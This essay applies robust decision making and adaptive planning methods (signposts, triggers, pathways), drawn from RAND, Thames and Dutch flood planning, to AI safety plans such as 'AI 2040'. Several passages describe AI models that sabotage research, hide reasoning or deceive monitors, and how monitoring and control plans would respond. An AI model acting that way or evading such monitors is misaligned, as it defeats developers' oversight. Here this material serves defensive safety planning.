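Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions to *AI 2040*, and many of the strongest have nothing to do with precision. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming, like Timothy B. Lee, see no reason to accept a slowdown. Mowshowitz disagrees with them about the technology but thinks they should oppose the plan given what they believe. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, says he has no idea which side is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on events, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them more open to a slowdown later. Mowshowitz likes this in theory but asks who would make such a promise and who would keep it.

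Other critics agree about the danger but reject the proposed remedy. Nate Soares expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, though he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, worries about "dry tinder": computing power would build up during the slowdown, so a race could restart much faster if the deal failed. The authors reply that each side could destroy the new data centres, and they are also interested in a version of the plan that limits computing power more and algorithms less. The writer Ramez Naam believes that so much control over computing would lead to authoritarian rule, whatever the authors intend. The authors respond that power would be more concentrated if one or two companies raced ahead in secret.

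Whether China would sign is another dispute about substance that more or less detail would not settle. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and doubts that a confident, rising country would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid falling behind. Kokotajlo's side concedes that the case for China signing would be much weaker if China caught up, but adds that the US would then have more reason to want a deal.

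The most direct criticism that Plan A is too exact comes from Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind. As quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he argues that the plan blends description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that the detail can create "a false sense of coherence". He adds that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The response replies that events will obviously never match the plan exactly, and that the value lies in the planning.

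This answers the complaint that the dates are wrong, but not the complaint that the plan blends recommendations with predictions, which Richard Ngo also made. Ngo commented on drafts and then published a critique, *Selective Optimism*. He could not tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism, and he advised removing the dates so that readers would focus on the content. Mowshowitz thinks critics would then have mocked the plan for having no dates. Kokotajlo admits that the team noticed the blending before publication and could have done more about it. A supplement separates the recommendations from the predictions, but some items mix the two. For example, the team recommends a payment to every citizen and some foreign aid, but only predicts that the share going to foreigners will be small.

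*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the opposite complaint, that the plan is not exact enough, and cites an episode from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, which would undermine safety checks done beforehand. Chinese regulators approve of the work, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. The critique objects that agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. Two countries that can wreck each other's economies would want to know how they will settle a dispute before either one does that damage. Radar can show when nuclear missiles are in the air, but here the warning would come from a panel of experts who rarely agree.

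The AI Futures Project replied that its team had debated how much structure to impose, that it would welcome a better design, and that even loose bargaining with open research would improve on the present. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign. The critique also tested the plan's privacy promises against the plan's own figures. The scenario allows the equivalent of 100,000 high-end chips for consumer use with guaranteed data deletion, and 100 billion, a million times as many, for use without that guarantee. The project replied that the plan would still work with far more private use. If the plan had promised only "strong privacy protections", the project could have avoided the question.

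### Plans for a single developer

*AI 2040* is mostly about governments. Two shorter documents from January 2025 cover what one company should do, and both address uncertainty without a year-by-year story.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* for the case in which AI can replace top researchers within a few years. At a minimum, he wants to prevent theft of the model and ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not secretly working against its developers. To be cautious, he assumes no major alignment breakthrough before then. His first layer of priorities includes keeping the model's written reasoning readable and honest, along with ways of controlling the model if that fails. The second includes longer-term research such as interpretability. Hobbhahn presents the post as a quick attempt,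 lists its limitations, and asks others to improve on it.

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, safety researcher Joshua Clymer describes three outcomes that an imaginary responsible developer called Magma might aim for: handing safety research to AIs it can trust, a long coordinated pause, or giving up its place at the frontier to warn the world. He offers rules of thumb instead of a schedule. For instance, Magma should keep up with its rivals until AI substantially accelerates AI research, and until then should spend most of its safety effort on preparation. Clymer calls the result an informal summary of a worldview, not a polished recommendation.

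Clymer's rules depend on what AI can do rather than on the year, so a wrong forecast affects them less. Hobbhahn does assume an early date, but as a scenario to prepare for. The drawback is that neither document assigns work to actual people with a budget, and an outsider could not use either one to check whether a company was on track.

Hobbhahn told Mowshowitz's readers that his first thought about *AI 2040* was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He had taken this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, when it might only mean that the problem is very hard. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, adds that a partial or clumsy version would still do some good. If so, one failed step need not ruin the rest. Tyler John, another commentator, still wanted something "more nimble".

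### How much a working story proves

A story in which a plan succeeds shows that success is possible under the conditions the author chose, but gives little evidence of how likely those conditions are. *AI 2040* openly assumes that the US government makes good decisions, while China and everyone else follow their own interests. The story therefore doesn't test how the most important actor would behave. A recommendation to a government has to suppose that the government might follow it, but a story built on that assumption isn't evidence that the government will.

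Failure to write a story is more informative, but it doesn't always mean the policy is weak. The author may lack imagination, or the policy may help a little in many futures without being decisive in any of them. The lack of a story also doesn't count as a failure if the company never tried to write one.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose one proposal in ten would work, and a skilled author could write a plausible success story for 95 percent of the good proposals and 60 percent of the bad ones. If the author succeeds, the chance that the proposal is good rises only from 10 percent to 15:

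0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.15.

If the author fails, the proposal's chance of working drops to about 1 percent. Now suppose that the story also has to survive hostile readers, who find holes in all but 20 percent of the bad proposals. If the good ones do as well as before, a surviving proposal has a 35 percent chance of working. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the hostile readers, who need a text specific enough to attack.

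## How robust decision making works

Robust decision making uses a computer to test several plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. The aim is to find a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well in many of them though it may be best in none. Hostile readers, by contrast, can test a plan only against the futures they think of. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method in their 2003 RAND study.

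Robust decision making grew partly out of an argument at RAND in 1982, when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and Britain sent ships to retake them. RAND had put a lot of work into detailed combat simulations. Sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war, since everyone knew which forces were involved and the voyage left plenty of time for analysis. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

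Bankes later answered them by distinguishing two uses of a model. A few models are accurate enough to stand in for the real world. The rest can only show what follows from a given set of assumptions, so an analyst should run them many times with different assumptions, without treating any one set as correct.

### Finding where a plan fails

Planners first list what they cannot control or foresee, the strategies they could choose, the outcomes they care about, and the relationships connecting these, usually in the form of a computer model. Helgeson describes a demonstration by Groves and Lempert on the water supply of California's South Coast. The uncertainties were 16 inputs to a model of urban water demand, covering population, behaviour and the economy. The strategies were 24 combinations of new supply projects and efficiency measures. The outcome was a single measure of overall cost between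 2000 and 2030. Groves and Lempert left out climate change for simplicity.

The next step is a stress test. Groves and Lempert sampled 500 futures, each with a different combination of values for the 16 inputs. They spread the sample evenly over ranges that experts thought possible, so it doesn't reflect how likely each future is. Testing 24 strategies in each of the 500 futures gives 12,000 results.

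They then focused on the strategy that was best under the state's own demand projections. They counted it as failing in any future where another strategy would have been cheaper by more than a set amount. The next step, scenario discovery, is to look for what the failures have in common.

A common tool for this is the patient rule induction method. Imagine each future as a dot in a room, red if the strategy fails there and green if it succeeds. The algorithm starts with a box around all the dots. It tries shaving a thin slice off each side and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of red dots inside. It is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one poor cut does little harm. Repeating this step produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes, and the analyst picks one. A big box catches most of the failures but also many successes, while a small one may be almost entirely red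 but miss failures elsewhere. The analyst can then set aside the dots in the chosen box and search the rest for another box.

Groves and Lempert chose two boxes defined by only three of the 16 inputs: population growth, how much water people would save without being asked, and the cost of efficiency measures. The strategy led to too little construction in the "Rapid Growth" box and too much in the "Soft Landing" box. Together the boxes contained 75 percent of the failures, and a little over 60 percent of the futures in each box were failures. The boxes describe the failures only roughly, but officials can remember two boxes and argue about three inputs, which they could hardly do with 16.

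### Revising and comparing

Once planners know where a strategy fails, they can try to repair it. Analysts working on the Colorado River searched for the best package of measures in each of many futures, then checked which measures appeared in most of the packages. A strategy could begin with those measures and delay the others until it became clearer which future was arriving. Planners then test the revised strategy the same way, and may change the original lists.

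When several strategies are left, the last step is to show the tradeoffs between them. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert did this at RAND for climate policy. They compared doing nothing, a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a tax and subsidies together. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they picked 1,611 futures that were as different as possible. All of these futures reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, yet their mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

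Robalino and Lempert soon ruled out doing nothing and subsidies alone. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, and combining the tax with subsidies did best otherwise. They drew a chart with the probability of high damage on one axis and the probability of slow-spreading technology on the other. A line across the chart separated the beliefs that favour the tax from those that favour the combination. Two people with different beliefs could find their positions on the chart and might discover that they favoured the same policy. The combination covered the larger area, partly because it did only slightly worse than the tax in the cases where the tax was better.

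Water agencies have been among the main users of robust decision making. For the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California, Lempert and Groves tested the agency's 2005 plan, which MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making* describes as static, against nine strategies that would adapt over time. RAND says the analysis "has proved very helpful" to the agency. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, which covers a larger neighbouring agency, reduced hundreds of simulations to three sets of conditions that would force major changes or investments, and proposed a way to watch for them. A related study for four North Carolina cities replaced fixed operating rules with triggers based on the current risk of a shortage.

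These examples show that agencies can use the method and that it changes their plans. They are weaker evidence that it improved anyone's water supply, since most of the reports come from the analysts themselves. Researchers have evaluated the method in some laboratory and field studies, but its developers accept that it needs many more.

### Regret

Groves and Lempert judged their strategy by comparing it with the alternatives, which is the idea behind regret. Regret is the difference, in a given future, between the result of the chosen strategy and the result of the best available one. In the notation used earlier for expected utility, the regret of strategy a in future s is

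R(a, s) = max over b of u(c(b, s)) − u(c(a, s)),

where b runs through every strategy on the list. The minimax regret rule, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest:

choose a to minimize [max over s of R(a, s)].

The formula contains no p(s), so people can apply it without agreeing on how likely each future is. It is also cautious, because it depends only on each strategy's worst case. Analysts often prefer a looser test, such as counting the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below some limit.

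### An invented example with four futures

Suppose an AI developer considers four futures, in which progress is slow or fast and the danger from its models is easy or hard to measure. The developer can follow a fixed plan written today, decide later as evidence comes in, or write a conditional plan with branches prepared in advance. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, there is no upper limit, and regret is in brackets.

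| Strategy | Slow, easy to measure | Slow, hard to measure | Fast, easy to measure | Fast, hard to measure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 90 (0) | 40 (20) | 60 (5) | 10 (25) | 25 |
| Deciding later | 80 (10) | 50 (10) | 30 (35) | 5 (30) | 35 |
| Conditional plan | 75 (15) | 60 (0) | 65 (0) | 35 (0) | 15 |

The conditional plan wins even though it comes last in the easiest future, because there the developer pays for monitoring and preparation that it never needs. Someone who is sure of that future should still choose the fixed plan. If the other three futures are equally likely, the fixed plan has the higher average score only when the probability of the easiest future is above about 53 percent.

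If the developer misses its triggers whenever progress is fast, the conditional plan's scores in the two fast futures fall to 30 and 5.

| Strategy | Slow, easy to measure | Slow, hard to measure | Fast, easy to measure | Fast, hard to measure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 90 (0) | 40 (20) | 60 (0) | 10 (0) | 20 |
| Deciding later | 80 (10) | 50 (10) | 30 (30) | 5 (5) | 30 |
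| Conditional plan, triggers missed | 75 (15) | 60 (0) | 30 (30) | 5 (5) | 30 |

The fixed plan performs best. A conditional plan whose triggers don't work is no better on this measure than deciding later, and the developer has also spent resources on preparation.

Real triggers would probably work some of the time. If q is the chance of missing them in a fast future, the conditional plan's average score where the danger is easy to measure is 65 − 35q, which is 35q − 5 below the fixed plan's 60. This shortfall exceeds 20, the fixed plan's largest regret, when q is greater than 5/7. So with these scores, the conditional plan is worth having unless the developer misses its triggers more than about 71 percent of the time. That figure applies only to this example, but a developer could ask the same question about a real plan and run drills to estimate q roughly.

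### What the method needs

The people filling in the table have to name the strategies, say which outcomes matter, and work out when each strategy fails, but they don't have to agree on how likely fast progress is. "Deciding later" is the hardest row to fill in, because its score depends on what the developer would then decide. If a developer promises only to respond as evidence arrives, nobody has enough detail to score that row. Opponents of detailed plans can therefore use the method without agreeing on a forecast, as they want, but they have to be much more specific about what they would do.

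The scores may be as falsely precise as the dates were. The conditional plan's 35 in the fast future with hard-to-measure danger looks especially doubtful, since it is a guess about how well a plan would work on a system nobody has seen. The developer can change a score and check whether the same plan still wins. If the 35 in the first table becomes zero, the conditional plan still wins, because every strategy does badly in that future. The 65 next to it matters much more, because the fixed plan wins if that score falls below 35. The developer therefore knows to spend its time on the 65.

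The same calculation shows a danger in using regret alone. If every available strategy ends in catastrophe in some future, they all have zero regret there, so that future has no effect on the choice. For AI, this could be the future that matters most. An absolute standard would reveal the problem. If the developer decided that any score under 50 was unacceptable, all three strategies would fail in the last column, and the developer should then look for a fourth, which might include not building the system.

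### Objections

Robust decision making is meant to avoid arguments about probability, but someone still has to choose which futures to test. In the South Coast study, experts set the range for each input. If planners then count the futures in which a strategy fails, widening a range has much the same effect as giving extreme values a higher probability. Minimax regret avoids the counting, but a single far-fetched future can determine which strategy it selects, so someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. That is a rough judgement of probability, so the method doesn't avoid probability entirely. But this judgement is easier to agree on than a number, because experts who disagree widely about the chance of a disaster can still accept that the test should include one.

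A harder problem is that the computer can only test what somebody has put into the model, so a strategy that survives ten thousand simulated futures can look safer than it is. Robalino and Lempert had an algorithm search for futures that would contradict their conclusions. It ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found no plausible ones, which is reassuring, but it could search only among the model's inputs. In the invented example, an analyst who never thought of missed triggers would recommend the conditional plan without any warning. Defenders can fairly reply that no planning method covers what nobody has imagined, and that searching for failures at least encourages people to imagine more.

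Minimax regret also has its own flaw, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose the first table also included racing ahead without checks, which scores 110 if progress is slow and the danger is easy to measure, and zero otherwise. Its largest regret is 65, the worst of any option. But it raises the best score in the easy future, so the conditional plan's largest regret rises from 15 to 35. The fixed plan's largest regret stays at 25, so the fixed plan now wins.

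Helgeson notes a similar effect in scenario discovery. When failure means losing to an alternative by too much, adding an alternative can change which conditions count as failure. This is defensible, since the racing option does reveal a gain that the conditional plan gives up. But it also lets whoever writes the list of options influence the result. A sensible precaution is to add and remove options and to try another rule. Choosing the strategy with the highest minimum score gives the conditional plan both times, because its lowest score is 35 whatever else is on the list.

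### Setting up the decision

Philosophers who study decisions mostly start with a table like the ones above and argue about the rule for choosing a row. Helgeson thinks the applied methods puzzle them because many have no such rule. These methods mainly help people make the table, which Helgeson calls structuring the decision. This step accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens. In the invented example, applying minimax regret takes a minute, but a real developer might need months to work out its conditional plan.

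Scenario discovery also goes against some of philosophers' advice on structuring decisions. James Joyce describes deliberation as dividing the possibilities more and more finely, whereas scenario discovery deliberately discards detail. Richard Bradley and Katie Steele suggest giving lower priority to more uncertain factors. Scenario discovery tends to give them higher priority, because experts assign them wide ranges, which make more difference to the results. This seems safer for AI, since a safety plan would be of little use if it left out whether alignment methods will keep working because nobody knows the answer.

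Helgeson also worries about bias, because the boxes describe the failures of one favoured strategy and so may be a poor basis for judging its rivals. Analysts can repeat the work with each strategy as the favourite, but decision theorists generally expect people to settle on one description of a problem before they choose. Different descriptions can lead to different choices. When Quinn and colleagues looked for the best ways to run four reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, small changes in how they framed the problem led to significantly different shortlists.

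### Attempts to use it for AI

So far, work on robust decision making for AI consists mainly of arguments for trying it. Nordström (2021) argued in *AI under great uncertainty* that governments deciding whether to use AI in public services may not know all their options or the consequences, or even where the problem begins and ends. This uncertainty makes the table harder to draw up as well as to fill in.

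The most detailed proposal is Max Reddel's *Rebooting AI Governance*, from 2023. Reddel suggests simulating AI companies, governments and the public as separate agents, each following its own rules. The simulations would vary uncertain factors such as how suddenly AI improves and how many secret projects exist. Each strategy would combine measures such as monitoring chip sales, requiring audits and licensing developers. An algorithm would search for combinations where any change that helped one goal would hurt another, then test them in tens of thousands of futures. Reddel calls the sketch very rough, and told a reader who asked what such a study had concluded that nobody had done one.

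Another reader asked how this differed from MTAIR, a project to map the arguments about AI risk and calculate probabilities from experts' estimates. The two could share much of their model. But MTAIR's longer-term aim was to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, while Reddel wants to know which policies still work if the estimates are wrong.

Three years later there was still very little to report. In June 2026, Dawn Drescher's *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* proposed a shared computer model that policy institutes could adapt, perhaps with a consultancy's help. Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. Others had produced games, scenarios and models of particular questions, including work by Vermeer and colleagues in 2025, but Drescher considered most of this work illustrative, not comprehensive. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* estimated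 when an event would happen and did not compare strategies.

Drescher seems too optimistic in seeing no major technical hurdle to applying a tested method to a new field. Hydrologists know a lot about how rain becomes drinking water, and Robalino and Lempert could check their model against fifty years of economic data. Nobody has a comparable account of how a safety measure would affect the behaviour of a superintelligence, or similar data to check it against. Smaller questions look more manageable, such as whether a developer's safety checks can keep up with its releases under different assumptions about staff, computing power and speed of progress.

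Drescher also warns that if many institutes build on one model, they may all miss the same thing, and that AI companies could use a public model to predict what their critics will do next. The method also relies on warning signs that appear early enough to act on. Drescher fears that where companies and governments all have reasons to keep their progress secret, the signs may appear only when it is already time to react.

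## How adaptive pathways, signposts and triggers work

A signpost is a warning sign that planners watch, and a trigger is the value at which they act on it. The main methods for choosing both come from the US Army, which had to plan decades ahead, and from places that need protection from rising seas.

### Assumption-based planning

In the late 1980s the US Army wanted to know what doctrine it would need thirty years later. It had been extrapolating trends, which works badly when trends break. RAND researchers developed an alternative, which Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners using it start from an existing plan and look for assumptions that might fail. In his 2002 book of the same title, Dewar calls the assumptions that matter most to a plan's success "load-bearing". The dangerous ones are also vulnerable, meaning a plausible event could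 overturn them within the period the plan covers.

To find out what might change, Dewar and colleagues asked sixteen people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had slept for thirty years. They had to guess the Army's new role after asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman and whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons. The questions showed what these experts thought could change, so the answers didn't matter.

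Dewar and colleagues warn against dismissing unlikely failures too soon. The Army had long assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. Planners could imagine several ways for that to end, such as a Soviet invasion, a request from the Europeans to leave, or the disappearance of the Soviet threat. The Soviet threat did disappear, though this would not have seemed the most plausible of them.

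For each vulnerable assumption, planners then choose signposts and two kinds of action. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for it to fail. Dewar illustrates these with a dinner date. If your car has been giving trouble, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. If you have booked a table on the patio, the weather forecast is a signpost.

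An AI developer might rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch sabotage. The load-bearing assumption is that the model uses the reasoning it writes down. One signpost would be how often the model uses a planted hint without mentioning it. As a shaping action, the developer could avoid training that rewards reasoning for looking harmless. As a hedge, the developer could build a second monitor that checks only the model's actions.

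A good signpost has to be unambiguous and genuine. The Army's planners struggled to find an unambiguous signpost for a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as global policeman. One UN intervention would not prove that this had happened, and neither would three out of four. New weapons were easier to watch for, because an army usually demonstrates a weapon years before it has many of them.

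The most favorable example of using signposts comes from the oil company Shell. It was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, which made sense only if gas stayed expensive. Prices might collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and Europe dropped an informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore watched for Soviet reformers, and their list of possible leaders included Mikhail Gorbachev. They also worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided overpaying for oil fields. After oil prices fell, Shell bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues took this story from Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at Shell, and his account of a success doesn't show how many other signposts Shell watched without result.

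Dewar and colleagues decide which actions can wait for a signpost by asking whether a warning will come and whether it will leave enough time to act. If both are true, planners can wait. They can also wait when no warning will come, provided the action would work quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise, they should consider acting now.

The method needs a fairly complete plan. Dewar and colleagues found it less useful for tentative plans, or plans written as if resources were unlimited, because these show few of the hard choices that rest on unstated assumptions. A developer that has published only its principles would gain little from the method.

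There is little evidence that this kind of planning works. Dewar and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the value of a planning method in the short term, and they count it as a success that planners find their method useful. In late 2000, Dewar told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. The company was less surprised than it might have been, but not fully prepared.

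### Dynamic adaptive planning

Planners use Dewar's signposts to detect when an assumption may be failing. In 2001 Warren Walker and two colleagues proposed that planners also prepare their response in advance. Walker later developed the idea with Vincent Marchau and Jan Kwakkel under the name dynamic adaptive planning.

The planners begin with a basic plan they can start immediately. They protect it with shaping and hedging actions, choose signposts, and give each signpost a trigger. They then prepare four kinds of response. The examples below are invented.

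| Response | What happens to the basic plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | It stays the same, with more protection | The monitor starts missing sabotage, so the developer adds a second monitor |
| Corrective | Part of it changes | The developer stops using the model on its own security software |
| Capitalizing | It changes to exploit good news | A better test becomes available, so the developer drops a slower one |
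| Reassessment | The planners start again | The model turns out to have deceived both monitors, so the developer withdraws it and rewrites the plan |

Reassessment is needed when a finding undermines the reasoning behind the plan. If the model has learned to deceive monitors in general, adding a third monitor won't solve the problem. The planners can't know in advance what their new plan will be, but they can decide what would make them stop using the old one and what to do until the new one is ready.

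### Maps of possible actions

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, with Kwakkel, Walker and Judith ter Maat, combined this approach with work on the limits of flood defences and called the result dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Curran, Wreford and Logan (2023) explain it for New Zealand planners in *Decision-making in our uncertain world*.

The planners draw something like a metro map. The horizontal axis shows the uncertain condition, such as how far the sea has risen. Each possible action is a horizontal line that ends at its threshold, the point where the action stops being adequate. A sea wall's line might end at half a metre and a tidal barrier's at two metres. Vertical lines show where planners can switch from one action to another, and any route across the map is a pathway. Since the axis shows sea level instead of years, people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can use the same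 map.

Curran and colleagues give the example of a coast where a sea-level rise of 0.8 metres would be intolerable. The council needs a new defence in place by then, so it must decide on one at 0.5 metres, the trigger. It also needs time before that decision to study the options and consult residents, so it starts this work at 0.2 metres, which the paper calls the signal.

The 0.3-metre rise from the trigger to the threshold must take at least as long as the building work. It takes 30 years at 10 millimetres a year, but only 15 at 20 millimetres. If the new defence takes 25 years to build, the same trigger leaves enough time at the lower rate but comes ten years too late at the higher one. The position of the trigger therefore depends on the speed of change, although the map doesn't. Curran and colleagues suggest calculating the trigger's position from the worst climate scenario, which is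 cautious but may mean building too early.

They also prefer not to fix the whole route in advance. The council prepares several actions and chooses the next one when the time comes. This avoids building something that conditions no longer justify, but it makes the plan harder to fund and explain. It also allows later officials to choose badly, and Curran and colleagues know of no way to make those officials keep to the plan.

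Planners used the method for the Hutt River in New Zealand. They reduced a long list of flood measures to three actions, which could be combined into six pathways. They found one option too expensive in the short term and took two others to the public. The plan they adopted is due for review after ten years, or earlier if a trigger is met. The suggested triggers included heavier rainfall and signs that residents could no longer cope with repeated floods. Residents' ability to cope would be hard to measure, though it may be closer to what people care about.

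### The Thames

The Environment Agency, England's public body for flood protection, published the best-known adaptive plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012. The plan covers London and the rest of the tidal Thames. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) lists the main options as building a new barrier or improving the present one, together with raising defences up and down the river.

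Britain began thinking seriously about a barrier after the North Sea flood of 1953, and the Thames Barrier came into operation in 1982. The current plan allows about as long for the next defence, which the government is to choose by 2040 and which should be working by 2070.

The Environment Agency watches ten indicators, ranging from sea level and river flows to people and property (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021). Sea level helps it judge when to raise defences and when to build a major new one (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2016). The agency monitors changes in the estuary every five years and revises the whole plan every ten (Environment Agency, *Taking an adaptive approach*). It has kept to this timetable so far, with monitoring reviews in 2016, 2021 and 2026.

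The reviews have changed the plan. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* reports that by 2021 sea level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster, although most were still in good condition. When the agency revised the plan in 2023, it brought the choice of a long-term defence forward from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. In practice the plan's main triggers are dates, which the agency recalculates as it learns more about the sea.

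The agency also found mistakes of its own. The original plan projected that the estuary would lose 1,200 hectares of habitat between high and low tide by 2105. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* corrects this to 598 hectares. Without a scheduled review, the error might have stayed in the plan much longer.

Some of the signposts are noisy. If the barrier closes too often, engineers have less time for maintenance, so the number of closures is an obvious signpost. But the barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14 and only once the next winter. Most of the 50 closures were to make room for river water after exceptionally heavy rain, and had little to do with the sea. A trigger based on a single winter would have given a false alarm, while one based on a ten-year average would respond slowly to a real change. The 2021 review listed barrier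 closures among the things the agency needed to understand better.

The projections behind the plan are another weak point. According to the London Climate Change Partnership, the updated plan uses rates of sea level rise similar to the "likely" range of the UN's climate panel. The panel uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66 percent, so there could be a one-in-three chance that sea level rise falls outside the range. That risk is acceptable if reviewers notice such a departure in time.

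### The Dutch delta

The Netherlands has a national Delta Programme for flood protection and fresh water, with a commissioner who reports to parliament every year and a full review of its strategies every six years. Since 2017, Dutch law has also set two limits on the yearly chance of failure for each stretch of the main dikes. The upper limit, which the dike must not exceed, might be 1 in 1,000. The lower limit, called the signalling value, is the trigger for action and might be 1 in 3,000. When the chance of failure rises above the signalling value, the local water authority starts preparing to strengthen the dike, so that the work is finished before the chance reaches 1 in 1,000.

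Engineers calculate a chance of 1 in 3,000 from models of storms, rivers and soil, because the authority can't observe it directly. A dike can therefore cross the signalling value when engineers improve a model. That isn't necessarily a false alarm, since the old model may have been too optimistic.

The programme has also kept some expensive choices open. In 2008 a government committee recommended letting the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, rise by as much as 1.5 metres so that it could still drain into a higher sea. In 2014 the government decided to install pumps instead and keep the average winter level the same until 2050, with a smaller rise possible later. On a pathways map, the later rise is a transfer from pumping to a higher lake, which the Dutch may never need to make.

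Sea level itself is a slow signal, because wind can change the average level on the Dutch coast by several centimetres from one year to the next, while the long-term rise is only a few millimetres a year. For a long time, researchers studying the coast's tide gauges found no clear acceleration. In 2022 a team that included Kwakkel showed that the rise had sped up in the early 1990s, from about 1.7 to 2.7 millimetres a year. Detecting the change had taken about thirty years. The Dutch could tolerate the delay because the sea had risen only about three centimetres more in that time than it would have at the old rate.

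These cases are good evidence that governments can keep an adaptive plan going for more than a decade and revise it when the facts change. It is too early to know whether these plans will leave London and the Netherlands safer at the end of the century than well-designed fixed plans would have.

### Timing a trigger for AI

The calculation for a sea wall also works for AI, except that AI abilities have tended to grow by multiplication. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. Noticing the problem and responding to it takes ten months. If D is the dangerous task length, L the time needed to respond and d the time in which task length doubles, the trigger is

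T = D / 2^(L/d).

With a doubling time of four months, ten months is 2.5 doublings, so the trigger is 160 / 2^2.5, or about 28 hours. Published analyses of METR's measurements have also supported doubling times of 89 days and seven months, depending mostly on the years covered. The last column shows the results if the developer could respond in four months.

| Doubling time | Trigger with ten months to respond | Trigger with four months to respond |
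|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 hours | 62 hours |
| Four months | 28 hours | 80 hours |
| Seven months | 59 hours | 108 hours |

The right trigger therefore depends on the disputed growth rate. Suppose the developer sets the trigger at 28 hours, but task length doubles every 89 days. AI will reach 160 hours a little over seven months after the trigger, and the response will be nearly three months late. If the developer sets the trigger at 15 hours and task length doubles every seven months, the response will be ready fourteen months early. That could mean unnecessary restrictions for all that time, which a developer might still accept if being late could be catastrophic.

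A faster response makes the growth rate less important. With ten months to respond, the highest trigger in the table is four times the lowest, but with four months it is less than twice the lowest. People who disagree about the speed of progress might therefore agree to spend money on responding faster, such as by writing the emergency procedures now and rehearsing them. The response time has to include the wait between tests, because a developer that tests every six months may lose most of its warning time before the next test.

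The triggers are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Of the six triggers in the table, only the 15-hour one is below that limit, and a faster response raises the trigger further into the range METR can't measure well. To measure the higher triggers reliably, somebody would have to build longer tasks and pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

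If a test shows half the true task length, the developer reacts one doubling time late, which is four months in the middle row. Under Dewar and colleagues' rule, if nobody can measure the signpost well enough to give sufficient warning, the developer should consider taking the action now or finding something else to watch. The formula assumes smooth growth, but a single new model could jump from below the trigger to well above it.

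### What an adaptive plan has to contain

Based on these methods, an adaptive plan seems to need at least eight parts. The table compares the Thames plan with an invented plan for Okafor's team, which hid 500 acts of sabotage to test a monitor.

| Part | Thames Estuary 2100 | Okafor's team |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Protect people and property from tidal floods | Stop the model from sabotaging the company's research |
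| Assumptions | The sea rises roughly as projected | Real sabotage resembles the planted kind |
| Signposts | Ten indicators, including sea level | Planted acts that the monitor misses each month |
| Triggers | Dates, recalculated from sea level | More than 5 misses in 500 |
| Prepared actions | Higher defences, and a new or improved barrier | Take the model off research code and have people check its recent work |
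| Lead times | About 30 years for a barrier | Two days to remove the model, three weeks to check its work |
| Owner | Shared between several bodies | Okafor, who can remove the model without asking anyone |
| Rule for revision | Monitoring every five years, full review every ten | Review every three months and after any real sabotage |

Several AI developers have published triggers, but a trigger is of little use without the other parts. The lead time determines whether the trigger comes early enough. Without an owner, everybody may agree that the trigger has been reached but wait for someone else to act. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* assigns maintenance to the owners of the defences, and the agency plans upgrades with them and with local councils. Sharing responsibility this way can work when decisions take years, but it would be risky if an AI model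 had to be offline in two days.

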